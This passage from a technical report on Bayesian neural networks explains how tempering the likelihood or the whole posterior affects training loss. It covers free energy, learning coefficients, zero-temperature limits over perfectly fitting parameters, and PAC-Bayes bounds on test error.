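| 0.1 | 1.905 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.052 |
| 0.01 | 1.990 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.005 |

Cooling concentrates the posterior around the line of perfect fits but doesn't reduce its spread along the line, which in this case equals the prior's. In nonlinear networks, the distribution over perfect fits also depends on the shape of the loss around them.

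### Training loss falls as 1/T rises

The fall in the last column is general. Write $\beta=1/T$ for the inverse temperature and define the free energy as $F(\beta)=-\log Z$, with $Z$ now a function of $\beta$. (Physicists usually divide this by $\beta$.) Differentiating under the integral sign brings down a factor of $L$:

$$F'(\beta)=\frac{\int L\,p\,e^{-\beta L}\,d\theta}{\int p\,e^{-\beta L}\,d\theta}=\mathbb{E}_\beta[L].$$

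Differentiating the quotient once more gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\mathbb{E}_\beta[L]=F''(\beta)=-\mathbb{E}_\beta[L^2]+\mathbb{E}_\beta[L]^2=-\mathrm{Var}_\beta(L).$$

A variance is never negative, so raising $1/T$ never raises the expected training loss, and lowers it unless $L$ is constant. Watanabe (2012) proves this in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, as a step towards a method for comparing models. The result holds for any network and prior, whether or not the model is true. It applies only to the training data, so it doesn't show whether test predictions improve. Zhang uses the same derivative to connect the cold posterior effect with underfitting.

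In the two-weight example, the expected loss is $1/(1+2\beta)+2/(1+2\beta)^2$. Its slope at $\beta=1$ is $-14/27$, about $-0.519$, and calculating the variance of $L$ directly gives 0.519.

The free energy also puts the contest between volume and fit into one formula. McGoff, Mukherjee and Nobel (2019), in *Gibbs Posterior Convergence and the Thermodynamic Formalism*, recall that the posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises expected loss plus KL divergence from the prior. With a temperature this becomes

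$$F(\beta)=\min_q\Big\{\tfrac1T\,\mathbb{E}_q[L]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

This is the objective of variational inference without the restriction to simple distributions. The KL term measures how much prior volume $q$ gives up. If $q$ is the prior restricted to a region of prior mass $m$, the KL term is exactly $-\log m$. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) uses this identity to define the complexity of a learning task. In the two-weight example at $T=1$, the free energy of 1.216 consists of 0.556 for misfit and 0.660 for volume. At $T=0.1$ the volume term rises to 1.953, because misfit has ten times the weight and a tighter fit is then worth the lost volume.

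Trying one particular $q$ in the formula gives a useful ceiling. Take the prior restricted to settings with loss at most $e$. Its expected loss is at most $e$ and its KL term is $-\log V(e)$. The tempered posterior does at least as well on the combined objective, and its own KL term is not negative, so

$$\mathbb{E}_T[L]\;\le\;e+T\log\frac{1}{V(e)}.$$

For the invented network, with $e=5$, the ceiling is $5+1000\,T$. It is 1,005 at $T=1$ and 10 at $T=0.005$.

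The specific heat is the rate at which the expected loss rises with temperature. Since $\beta=1/T$, the chain rule gives

$$C(T)=\frac{d}{dT}\mathbb{E}_T[L]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_T(L)}{T^2}.$$

In physics, a tall, narrow peak in this quantity marks a phase transition, where a small change in temperature reorganises the whole system. A network with such a peak would switch abruptly between fitting its training data and ignoring them. Baldock and Marzari looked for a jump in the training loss of their digit classifier between $T=0.01$ and $T=100$ and found none. The loss was close to zero at low temperatures and rose gradually, eventually exceeding the loss from giving all ten digits equal probability. Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, tracked a related quantity, the sum of the variances of the individual observations' log-likelihoods, in a mixture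 of two Gaussians fitted to 200 points. This sum also changed smoothly at inverse temperatures from 0.25 to 2. Both models are small, so these results cannot rule out abrupt changes in a large network.

### How much probability stays on poor fits

An average can hide a minority of bad settings. A second argument bounds the probability of all settings with loss above a chosen level $e$. Their weight before normalisation is at most $e^{-e/T}$, because each has a factor below that and the prior mass cannot exceed 1. The normalising constant $Z(T)$ is at least the contribution from settings with loss at most $e/2$, which is at least $V(e/2)\,e^{-e/(2T)}$. Dividing the first by the second gives

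$$\pi_T(L>e)\;\le\;\frac{e^{-e/(2T)}}{V(e/2)}.$$

As $T$ falls, the numerator goes to zero while the denominator stays fixed. If $V(e/2)$ is positive for every $e>0$, the probability of any fixed amount of misfit therefore goes to zero. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (Bras, 2021) proves a more general statement in the same way, but splits at a third of the loss level because it has no prior to keep the total mass finite.

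The speed depends on the volume. For the invented network, with $V(5)=e^{-1000}$ and $e=10$, the bound is

$$\pi_T(L>10)\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(1000-\frac{5}{T}\Big).$$

The upper bound is below 1 only when $T$ is below 0.005. It is $e^{-250}$ at $T=0.004$ but about $e^{167}$ at $T=0.006$, which gives no information because every probability is at most 1.

The posterior may still fit well at $T=0.006$ even though the bound fails there. In the earlier table, a loss of 10 was already typical at $T=0.05$, ten times the temperature the bound requires. The bound is similarly loose in the two-weight example. At $T=0.1$, it limits the probability of a loss above 0.5 to at most 0.54, while the true probability is about 0.002.

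Baldock and Marzari's work makes it possible to put a real classifier into the bound. They estimated $\log Z$ at $T=1$ for their network with three hidden layers and 500 training images, starting from a quadratic approximation with a known integral and correcting it in 100 small steps. Their figures give $\log Z\approx-2485$, with a standard deviation of 173 across repeated calculations. For comparison, assigning every digit a probability of 1/10 gives a log-likelihood of $-1151$ on the same images. Since $Z(1)\ge V(e)\,e^{-e}$ for every $e$, we have

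$$V(5)\;\le\;e^{5-2485}=e^{-2480}.$$

With $e=10$ the bound then becomes informative only below $T\approx0.002$.

The estimate assumes that one peak dominates the posterior. Relabelling the hidden units produces at least $(40!)^3$, or about $e^{331}$, equivalent copies of any peak. Including them all would raise the temperature only to about 0.0023. The very wide uniform prior also matters because it includes many large-weight networks that make confident mistakes.

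### Half a temperature per constrained direction

How fast $V(e)$ shrinks as $e$ approaches zero determines how close a typical posterior sample comes to a perfect fit. Suppose $V(e)=c\,e^{k/2}$ over the range of losses that matters, for some constants $c$ and $k$. This is the usual scaling when the loss is quadratic in $k$ directions around the zero-loss set and flat in the others. A loss of at most $e$ then keeps the parameters within a distance proportional to $\sqrt e$ of the zero-loss set in each of the $k$ directions, so the volume is proportional to $(\sqrt e)^k=e^{k/2}$.

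The prior density of the loss is the derivative $V'(e)$, proportional to $e^{k/2-1}$. Tempering multiplies it by $\exp(-e/T)$, and the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_T[L]=\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{k/2}\,\exp(-e/T)\,de}{\int_0^\infty e^{k/2-1}\,\exp(-e/T)\,de}=T\,\frac{\Gamma(k/2+1)}{\Gamma(k/2)}=\frac{kT}{2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which satisfies $\Gamma(x+1)=x\,\Gamma(x)$. The loss follows a gamma distribution with standard deviation $T\sqrt{k/2}$, and the specific heat is $k/2$ at every temperature.

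This is the equipartition theorem from physics, by which each quadratic direction has an average energy of $T/2$. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that this average does not depend on how sharp the direction is. For a loss $a\theta^2/2$ with sharpness $a$, the posterior variance is $T/a$, so the average loss is $\tfrac a2\cdot\tfrac Ta=T/2$ for any $a$. Completely flat directions add nothing. *Learning Capacity* (2023) makes the corresponding point about a quantity analogous to specific heat, which equals half the rank of the matrix of second derivatives, or half the number of parameters when that matrix has full rank.

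The two-weight example has one constrained direction, so $k=1$. The formula gives expected losses of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 at the three temperatures, close to the exact values of 0.556, 0.052 and 0.005. The exact value at $T=1$ is higher because of the prior, which the approximation treats as constant near the line of perfect fits.

A large network at $T=1$ therefore has a loss well above zero. The hypothetical network has $k=400$, so its loss at $T=1$ averages 200 with a standard deviation of 14, and the probability of a loss of 10 or less is about $10^{-179}$. Lowering the average to 10 requires a temperature of 0.05.

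A loss of 200 summed over 50,000 training examples is 0.004 nats per example, which hardly matters. But the loss per example can be much larger. In regression with one output, $n$ observations can constrain at most $n$ directions. A network flexible enough to fit them all independently has $k=n$, and its expected loss is around $n/2$, or half a nat per observation. With noise variance 1, this corresponds to an average squared error of 1, so the posterior at $T=1$ leaves errors about as large as the noise that the likelihood assumes. This is correct behaviour if the labels really contain that much noise.

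Adding parameters raises the $T\log(1/V)$ term in the ceiling on expected loss only if it shrinks $V(e)$, the prior mass of good fits. Vaintrob and Hänni compare ways of scaling a network's output as the number $N$ of hidden units per layer grows. In one family of scalings, the prior over functions converges to a fixed Gaussian process, so $V(e)$ converges too. They study mean-field scaling, in which the output is a plain average over hidden units and $V(e)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-sN}$, where the constant $s$ depends on the task and the accuracy required. Their loss is the average squared error over all inputs, not the training loss. To keep $T\log(1/V)$ from growing with $N$, they let $1/T$ grow in proportion to $N$. This is one possible reason why Wenzel and colleagues found lower optimal temperatures in wider networks, although those networks used a different scaling.

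Approximating the posterior can add a volume penalty that the exact posterior does not have. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) analyses mean-field variational inference in very wide networks with linear units. Without tempering, the approximate posterior returns to the prior regardless of the data. If $T$ is proportional to $1/M^c$, where $M$ grows with the width, the average prediction reaches the least-squares fit once $c$ exceeds 1/2.

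### Singular models and the learning coefficient

The exponent $k/2$ assumes that every direction is either quadratic or completely flat, which is often false in neural networks. If the loss grows as $\theta^4$ in some direction, then $V(e)$ scales as $e^{1/4}$ and the expected loss is $T/4$ instead of $T/2$. The posterior also narrows more slowly as $T$ falls, with a width proportional to $T^{1/4}$. At $T=10^{-4}$ the width is of order 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a quadratic direction.

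Statisticians call a model singular when different parameter settings give the same predictions or when the matrix of second derivatives is not strictly positive definite at the optimum. The two-weight model is a harmless case, since rewriting it in terms of the sum leaves an ordinary model with one parameter. In neural networks the set of optimal parameters can cross itself or have sharp corners, and no change of variables removes the problem. Watanabe's theory covers these models by replacing $k/2$ with a learning coefficient $\lambda$, defined by the scaling

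$$V(e)\approx c\,e^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1e\Big)^{m-1},$$

where $m$ is a whole number that affects only the logarithmic factor. The expected loss above the minimum is then approximately $\lambda T$.

A regular model with $d$ parameters has learning coefficient $\lambda=d/2$. One of Watanabe's examples is a neural network with three parameters, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose expected excess loss per observation is $(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$. Its learning coefficient is 3/4, half the 3/2 of a regular model with three parameters. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, also replace $d/2$ with a smaller number, in a version of the theory where the sample size acts as the inverse temperature.

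The raw parameter count can give far too high an estimate of the expected training loss, as it does for Baldock and Marzari's classifier. With 256 inputs, three hidden layers of 40 units and ten outputs, the classifier has 13,970 weights and biases, so a rule of $T/2$ per parameter predicts an expected loss of 6,985 nats at $T=1$. The expected loss cannot exceed the free energy, which is the expected loss plus a non-negative KL term. Baldock and Marzari estimate the free energy at 2,485 nats, little more than a third of the predicted loss.

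Measuring $\lambda$ directly is harder. Watanabe proves that one can estimate it by dividing the difference in expected loss at two temperatures by the difference in temperature. In the two-weight example, temperatures of 0.1 and 0.01 give an estimate of 0.524, and the true value is 0.5. But the theorem assumes a growing data set and temperatures proportional to $\log n$. For 50,000 examples, $\log n$ is 10.8, which is far above the temperature of a cold posterior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves a related limit for more general losses, also for growing data sets. At very low temperatures on a fixed training set, the relevant exponent is that of the training loss, which may differ from the one Watanabe's method estimates.

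Scherlis and Belrose found that in Pythia 31M, the volume of parameter settings close to the trained network grew as a power of the permitted KL divergence, with an exponent consistent with half the number of parameters. Studies of the learning coefficient find lower values in practice. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from measuring closeness by KL divergence instead of training loss, or from the Gaussian prior, which cuts off flat directions.

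Classification departs from the power law in another way. A classifier with a softmax output, which converts unbounded scores into probabilities, never assigns a probability of exactly 1 while its weights are finite. The zero-loss set is therefore empty, and "perfect fit" means a loss below some tiny threshold. For a single weight $w$ with a standard Gaussian prior and loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$, reducing the permitted loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks $V$ by a factor of about $10^{14}$, whereas one quadratic direction would shrink it by a factor of 10. The bound on poor fits still applies because $V(e)$ remains positive, but no single exponent describes how $V(e)$ shrinks as $e$ approaches zero.

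### Where a cold posterior ends up

A cold posterior sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood. Its density is proportional to $e^{-U(\theta)/T}$, where the posterior energy $U$ is the training loss $L$ plus the negative log prior. The earlier arguments then apply to $U$ instead of $L$, so as $T$ falls, probability concentrates where $U$ is smallest, at the MAP estimate.

In the two-weight example, $U$ is quadratic with its minimum at $w_1=w_2=2/3$. Dividing $U$ by $T$ leaves the minimum in place and multiplies every variance by $T$.

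| T | Fitted sum | Variance of the sum | Variance along the unconstrained direction | Expected training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 0.1 | 1.333 | 0.067 | 0.1 | 0.256 |
| 0.01 | 1.333 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.226 |

The fitted sum never approaches 2, and the training loss levels off at 0.222. The collapse along the unconstrained direction also affects predictions. For example, the observation carries no information about the difference $w_1-w_2$, so likelihood tempering at $T=0.01$ leaves its standard deviation at the prior value of 1.41. The cold posterior reduces it to 0.14, which makes predictions of the difference more confident without any data to support them.

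Other models also fail to interpolate at the MAP estimate. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, point out that the gradient of the loss is zero at every interpolating parameter setting. The gradient of $U$ there is therefore the gradient of the negative log prior. Unless that is zero too, a small step towards higher prior density lowers $U$, so the interpolating setting cannot be the MAP estimate. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the gradient of the negative log prior is zero only when all the weights are zero.

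Under likelihood tempering, the MAP estimate changes with the temperature. Hodgkinson and colleagues prove that any limit it reaches as $T\to0$ has the highest prior density of all settings that fit the training data perfectly. In the example, this limit is $w_1=w_2=1$, the point on the line closest to the origin. At any $T$ above zero, the estimate falls short of the line.

The two limits differ more when the prior is stronger relative to the data. In this example, the prior and the single observation have comparable strength. With a prior variance of 100 instead of 1, the MAP estimate of the sum at $T=1$ would be 1.990, and a cold posterior would come close to a perfect fit. A large training set can also outweigh the prior. Cooling a cold posterior does not always reduce its expected training loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to $1/T$ is minus the covariance of $L$ and $U$,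 which can be positive or negative because settings with higher prior density may fit worse.

Aitchison's translation between the two forms of tempering implies that Wenzel and colleagues' coldest ResNet-20 run, at $T=10^{-4}$ with prior variance 1, has the same posterior as likelihood tempering at $T=10^{-4}$ with prior variance $10^{-4}$. Compared with the run at $T=1$, it counts the data ten thousand times and narrows the prior standard deviation of each weight from 1 to 0.01. To isolate the effect of the likelihood with a cold posterior, an experimenter would have to multiply the Gaussian prior's variance by $1/T$ at each temperature.

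## Which perfectly fitting parameters are favoured

Cooling the likelihood moves the posterior onto parameters that fit the training data perfectly. A network with more parameters than training outputs usually has infinitely many of these, and they can give different predictions on new inputs. Predictions at low temperature therefore depend on how the posterior divides its probability among them. For squared loss, an exact formula gives this division in the low-temperature limit. The usual classification loss has no perfect fit at finite weights, so its limit is quite different.

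### The limit for squared loss

Suppose first that only a few isolated settings fit perfectly. The loss forms a bowl around each setting $\theta_i$, and the matrix of second derivatives $H_i$ describes the bowl's curvature. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of $\theta_i$ becomes proportional to $p(\theta_i)\det(H_i)^{-1/2}$. *A variational framework for modal estimation* (2026) derives the version without a prior from the classical Laplace method, citing Hwang (1980). With one parameter and two bowls of curvature 1 and 100, the widths at temperature $T$ are $\sqrt T$ and $\sqrt T/10$. If the prior density is equal at both, the wider bowl is ten times as probable.

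When the perfect fits form a continuous surface, the same calculation applies at right angles to it. Write $f(\theta)$ for the vector of all $N$ training outputs and $y$ for their targets, with training loss $L(\theta)=\tfrac12\|f(\theta)-y\|^2$. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix with one row per output, listing the derivatives of that output with respect to every parameter. A small step $\delta$ away from the surface changes the outputs by about $J\delta$, so the loss there is about $\tfrac12\|J\delta\|^2$. Integrating the likelihood factor over the $N$ perpendicular directions gives

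$$\int e^{-\|J\delta\|^2/(2T)}\,d\delta=(2\pi T)^{N/2}\det(JJ^\top)^{-1/2}.$$

The power of $T$ is the same everywhere on the surface and cancels on normalisation. The prior hardly changes across such a thin layer, so the limiting density per unit of surface area is

$$\pi_0(\theta)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\,\det(JJ^\top)^{-1/2}\qquad\text{where } f(\theta)=y.$$

Hodgkinson and colleagues derive this expression from the coarea formula, which splits an integral over all parameters into integrals over sets that give the same outputs. They show that integrating the right-hand side over the zero-loss set gives the prior density of the training outputs at the observed targets. The limit is therefore the prior conditioned on reproducing the targets exactly.

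A network with two weights illustrates both factors. Its output is the product $w_1w_2$, the weights have independent standard Gaussian priors, and the single target is 1. The zero-loss set is the hyperbola $w_1w_2=1$, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The Jacobian is $J=(w_2,w_1)$, so the Jacobian factor is $1/\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$.

| Weights | Prior density, relative to (1, 1) | Jacobian factor | Limiting density, relative to (1, 1) |
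|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 1 |
| (2, 1/2) | 0.325 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| (3, 1/3) | 0.029 | 0.331 | 0.013 |

At (3, 1/3) the output is more sensitive to the weights than at (1, 1), so a narrower band of weights fits well. At $T=0.01$ the standard deviation across the band is 0.033, compared with 0.071 at (1, 1). In a linear model $J$ is the same everywhere, so only the prior favours one perfect fit over another.

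### Flat regions and changes of coordinates

The Jacobian factor favours flat regions, where the parameters can change a lot without changing the training outputs much. For squared loss, the second-derivative matrix at a perfect fit is $J^\top J$, whose non-zero eigenvalues are those of $JJ^\top$. The determinant of $JJ^\top$ is the product of these eigenvalues, so it measures sharpness in every constrained direction, not just the steepest one.

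However, flatness depends on the coordinates. If we describe the positive branch in the product network by $s=\log w_1$ instead of by length along the curve, the limiting density of $s$ is proportional to $\exp(-\cosh 2s)$, which is the prior density at that point with no Jacobian factor. Equal steps in $s$ cover a greater length of the curve where the weights are large, and this exactly cancels the penalty for sharpness.

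A well-known objection to explaining good prediction by flat minima is that a change of coordinates can make a wide minimum narrow without altering the function the network computes. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, replies that the prior has to be transformed along with the parameters, so the prior probability of each region stays the same.

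### When the formula applies

Hodgkinson and colleagues assume that the outputs and the prior are smooth, although they say this can be relaxed considerably. They also assume that $J$ has full rank on the zero-loss set, that $p(\theta)\det(JJ^\top)^{-1/2}$ has a finite integral over parameter space, and that the normalising constant stays bounded as $T$ falls.

The Jacobian can lose full rank even in the product network. With a target of 0 instead of 1, the zero-loss set is the two axes, which cross at the origin, where $J=(0,0)$. The Jacobian factor along an axis is $1/|w|$, whose integral diverges near zero. The posterior therefore collapses onto the origin, though only at a logarithmic rate in $T$. Watanabe's theory of singular models covers crossings of this kind. Bras treats a related failure at a single minimum, where the usual Gaussian integral diverges if the second-derivative matrix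 is not positive definite.

The formula describes the zero-temperature limit, but real experiments use a positive temperature. De Bortoli and Desolneux (2021), in *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures*, bound the distance between the limiting distribution and the distribution at small $T$. Léger and Vialard (2022), in *A geometric Laplace method*, calculate the leading correction for a family of problems whose minima form a surface. This correction is proportional to $T$ and depends on how the surface curves, so no single temperature is cold enough for every network.

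### A spread of solutions or a single one

With a fixed prior, the posterior's zero-temperature limit is usually spread over the whole zero-loss set. Narrowing the prior while cooling can produce a different limit. In *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023) stress that the result depends on whether the temperature or the prior's width shrinks faster.

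The product network makes this easy to check. Let the prior variance of each weight be $v$. For a given product $u=w_1w_2$, the smallest possible value of $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is $2|u|$, so the posterior mode minimises

$$\frac{(u-1)^2}{2T}+\frac{|u|}{v}.$$

The solution is $u=1-T/v$ when $T$ is below $v$, and $u=0$ otherwise.

| What shrinks | Where the posterior ends up | Fitted product |
|---|---|---|
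| T, with v fixed at 1 | Spread along both branches of the hyperbola | 1 |
| T first, then v | The minimum-norm solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 |
| T and v together, with v = 4T | The MAP estimates for v = 4 at T = 1 | 0.75 |
| v first, then T | Zero weights | 0 |

With $v=1$, the standard deviation of $\log w_1$ on the positive branch is 0.43. It drops to about 0.05 at $v=0.01$, where nearly all the probability is close to (1, 1) or its mirror image. Under Aitchison's translation, a cold posterior reduces $T$ and $v$ in proportion, and it never reaches a perfect fit here.

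The difference between a spread and a minimum-norm solution grows with the number of directions that the data leave free. In linear regression with 1,000 weights, 100 independent observations and $v=1$, a sample from the fixed-prior limit is the minimum-norm solution plus a random vector of length about 30 in the 900 free directions. The random part averages to zero, so the average prediction for a new input is the same as the minimum-norm prediction. The two limits therefore differ only in their predictive uncertainty, although in a nonlinear network they can also differ in the average prediction.

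### The interpolating information criterion

Hodgkinson and colleagues use the second ordering in the table to compare models that all fit the training data perfectly. They take $T$ to zero, approximate the normalising constant for a narrow prior, and choose the prior width that makes the data most probable. Let $\theta_0$ be the mode of the prior and $\theta^*$ the interpolating parameter setting with the highest prior density, and let $R$ be the negative log prior density before rescaling. Up to constants, their interpolating information criterion (IIC) is

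$$\mathrm{IIC}=\log\big[R(\theta^*)-R(\theta_0)\big]+\frac1N\log\det(JJ^\top)+\frac{K}{N}-\log N,$$

with $J$ evaluated at $\theta^*$. Smaller is better. The first term penalises solutions far from the prior mode, and the second penalises sharpness. The quantity $K$ compares the curvature of $R$ along the zero-loss set at $\theta^*$ with its curvature at the prior mode. It is zero for linear regression with a Gaussian prior, where the criterion becomes, for an input matrix $X$ with $n$ rows,

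$$\mathrm{IIC}=2\log\|\theta^*\|+\frac1n\log\det(XX^\top)-\log n.$$

The first two terms belong together because rescaling the inputs changes each of them but not their sum. If we multiply every input by 10, the weights shrink tenfold, the first term drops by $2\log 10$, and the second rises by the same amount. A criterion based on either term alone would rank two models differently even though they make identical predictions.

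The derivation requires a unique $\theta^*$. Neural networks violate this condition because relabelling the hidden units gives other parameter settings with the same outputs and, at least for the usual priors, the same prior density.

Hodgkinson and colleagues also connect the criterion to test error through a PAC-Bayes bound. Such bounds limit the average test error of a distribution over parameters to its training error plus a penalty, which grows with the distribution's KL divergence from the prior and shrinks with the size of the training set. Their bound increases with the IIC and includes terms for noise and the required confidence. It holds asymptotically, as $T$ goes to zero and then $n$ goes to infinity, so it provides no guarantee for a particular finite data set.

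### Cross-entropy has no finite perfect fit

The formula for $\pi_0$ does not cover cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood that most classifiers use, because no parameters make that loss exactly zero. Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest using the Brier score instead, which reaches zero at a definite set of outputs.

Take the earlier one-weight classifier, with a standard Gaussian prior and a loss of $\log(1+e^{-w})$ on a single training example. Under likelihood tempering, the mode minimises

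$$\frac1T\log(1+e^{-w})+\frac{w^2}{2},$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $w(1+e^w)=1/T$. For small $T$ the solution is about $\log(1/T)-\log w$, so it grows slightly more slowly than $\log(1/T)$.

| T | Mode of w | Probability of the training label at the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.599 |
| 0.01 | 3.359 | 0.966 |
| 0.0001 | 7.231 | 0.9993 |
| 0.000001 | 11.383 | 0.99999 |

Under the prior, the probability of a weight above 7.23 is only about 2 in $10^{13}$. Cooling the likelihood therefore pushes the posterior into regions that are extremely unlikely under the prior, and the predictions become increasingly confident.

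Similar growth occurs whenever some setting classifies all the training examples correctly and scaling up its weights makes it more confident. Suppose that in a linear classifier, a weight vector of length 1 gives the least confident example a score of $g$, which is the margin for that direction. A vector in the same direction needs a length of roughly $\log(1/T)/g$ to bring the loss down to the order of $T$. A Gaussian prior penalises length, so it favours the direction with the largest margin. In deeper networks individual weights can grow more slowly, because the score depends on products of weights. If no setting separates the classes, a linear classifier's cross-entropy has a minimum at finite weights and the mode stays finite.

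A cold posterior avoids this growth because its mode doesn't move with the temperature. In the one-weight example, the mode stays at 0.401, where the training label has a probability of only 0.6. With 50,000 copies of the training point, the mode would be 8.66 at every temperature, and the label's probability would be 0.9998. A cold posterior can therefore also be very confident, but the amount of data and the width of the prior limit its confidence.

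### Counting mistakes instead

The situation changes again if the loss counts misclassified training examples, as 0–1 error does. Every parameter setting that makes no mistakes then has zero loss, however confident its predictions are. If a setting classifies every example correctly with some margin, small changes to its parameters leave all the classifications correct. The zero-loss set therefore contains a whole region of parameter space and has positive prior probability. Maurer proves this for binary classifiers with a positive margin on the training data, an adjustable bias and a prior density that is positive everywhere.

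At temperature $T$, the prior density of a parameter setting that makes $k$ mistakes is multiplied by $e^{-k/T}$. As $T \to 0$, the posterior becomes the prior restricted to settings that make no mistakes, with no Jacobian factor. In the one-weight example, this is the positive half of the Gaussian, which has a mean of 0.80. With cross-entropy, the same weight goes to infinity on the same data.

### Perfect fit and good prediction

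Large networks can also fit random labels perfectly, although this cannot help them predict the labels of new examples. A perfect fit therefore cannot by itself explain why a network predicts well. The total prior probability of the perfectly fitting parameters is more informative.

For a binary classifier with 0–1 error, let $V_0$ be the prior probability of making no mistakes on $n$ training examples. Maurer's bound implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a network sampled from the posterior that makes no training mistakes has a test error of at most

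$$1-e^{-B},\qquad B=\frac1n\Big(\log\frac1{V_0}+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\Big).$$

Since $1-e^{-B}$ is always below $B$, the bound is useful whenever $\log(1/V_0)$ is small compared with $n$. The bound holds at any temperature. Maurer considers a problem like MNIST, where 10,000 training examples give a test error of about 1%. The good networks then need a combined prior probability of only about $e^{-100}$, or $4\times10^{-44}$. With $V_0=e^{-100}$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 1.1%.

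Each parameter setting labels the 10,000 training inputs in one way, so the $2^{10000}$ possible labellings divide the prior between them. A random labelling therefore has an average share of $2^{-10000}$, or about $e^{-6931}$. With this share, the bound on test error is 50.05%, and the true test error is 50%. The posterior at low temperature fits both real and random labels, but the parameters that fit the real labels have a far larger share of the prior.

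All regions of good fit count towards $V_0$, including separate minima, and a wide minimum helps because it contributes more volume. The bound's weakness is that nobody can estimate a probability of $10^{-44}$ by drawing random networks from the prior. Maurer's paper also has no experiments.

### Estimating the bound from hotter posteriors

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, found a way around this problem. Since the expected training loss is the slope of the free energy, adding it up over all inverse temperatures from zero to $1/T$ gives the free energy itself. For a loss between 0 and 1, a sampled network with zero training loss has, with high probability, an expected loss on new data of at most

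$$\frac2n\Big(F+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\Big),$$

where $F$ is the free energy. If the training loss falls quickly while the posterior is still hot, $F$ stays small and the bound is good. Random labels take much more cooling to fit, which makes $F$ large.

Maurer and colleagues tested this on two-class problems, each with 8,000 training examples. On MNIST the classes were the digits 0–4 and 5–9, and on CIFAR-10 they were animals and vehicles. They sampled with a form of stochastic-gradient MCMC, mostly using a bounded version of cross-entropy as the loss. They multiplied the average loss by a parameter $\beta$, which corresponds to $n/T$ in this report's notation, so their coldest setting, $\beta=64{,}000$, is $T=1/8$. With a bounded loss, however, $T=1$ is not ordinary Bayes.

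| Data | Network | Bound at T = 8 | Bound at T = 1/8 | Test error at T = 1/8 | Calibration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two hidden layers | 17.7% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.77 |
| MNIST | three hidden layers | 23.5% | 13.1% | 5.5% | 0.26 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 8.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | two hidden layers | 29.1% | 22.7% | 17.2% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | three hidden layers | 36.4% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 0.24 |
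| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 23.3% | 20.3% | 9.0% | 0.18 |

The bounds at $T=8$ already rank the networks in the same order as their test errors at $T=1/8$. The two convolutional networks, LeNet-5 and VGG-16, have the lowest bounds and the lowest test errors. With random labels, the networks with two hidden layers reach a training error of about 10% or less at $T=1/8$, while the bound correctly stays above 50%.

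The last column is a reason for caution. A rigorous bound would need sampler steps of around $10^{-7}$, but Maurer and colleagues used 0.01 or 0.005. To compensate, they multiplied the estimated free energy by the smallest factor that kept the bound for random labels at 50% or more. This guarantees that the bounds for random labels are correct, so only the bounds for true labels test the method. For LeNet-5 the factor is 0.08, so the uncalibrated estimate was about twelve times as large. The method assumes that true and random labels need the same factor, which has a theoretical justification only in simplified settings such as linear regression.

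The bounds are also much looser on the full ten-class MNIST problem. A fully connected network had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 24.7%, and a convolutional network had an error of 1.8% and a bound of 20.3%. All these figures are averages over individual sampled networks. They support the link between prior volume and test error, but don't show whether the posterior predictive improves below $T=1$.

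### Posteriors that leave the training outputs unchanged

Instead of cooling a posterior until it fits, one can construct a distribution that varies only in directions the training data leave free. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, start from a trained network with parameters $\hat\theta$ and approximate its outputs by a linear function of the parameters. A change $\delta$ then leaves every training output unchanged if $J\delta=0$. To draw a sample, they take a random Gaussian vector $\varepsilon$, remove the part that would change the outputs, and add the rest to $\hat\theta$:

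$$\theta=\hat\theta+\big(I-J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}J\big)\varepsilon.$$

For a linear model with a Gaussian prior, this matches the low-temperature limit of likelihood tempering if $\hat\theta$ is the minimum-norm solution. The predictions have no variance on the training inputs, but they vary on a new input if the training outputs do not determine the model's output there. Miani and colleagues prove that the standard Laplace approximation of the linearised model, a Gaussian based on second derivatives at $\hat\theta$, gives predictions with positive variance even on the training inputs when $J$ has full rank.

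With 50,000 images and ten outputs, the matrix $JJ^\top$ has 500,000 rows and 500,000 columns, which makes it far too large to invert directly. Miani and colleagues therefore remove the unwanted part one minibatch at a time and cycle through the batches repeatedly, which converges to the same answer. A version that needs less computation preserves, to first order, only the loss on each example rather than all of its outputs.

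They compared these posteriors with the original network and other approximations. The CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy | Test log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 89.4% | 0.422 |
| Output-preserving posterior | 89.4% | 0.422 |
| Loss-preserving posterior | 85.5% | 2.643 |
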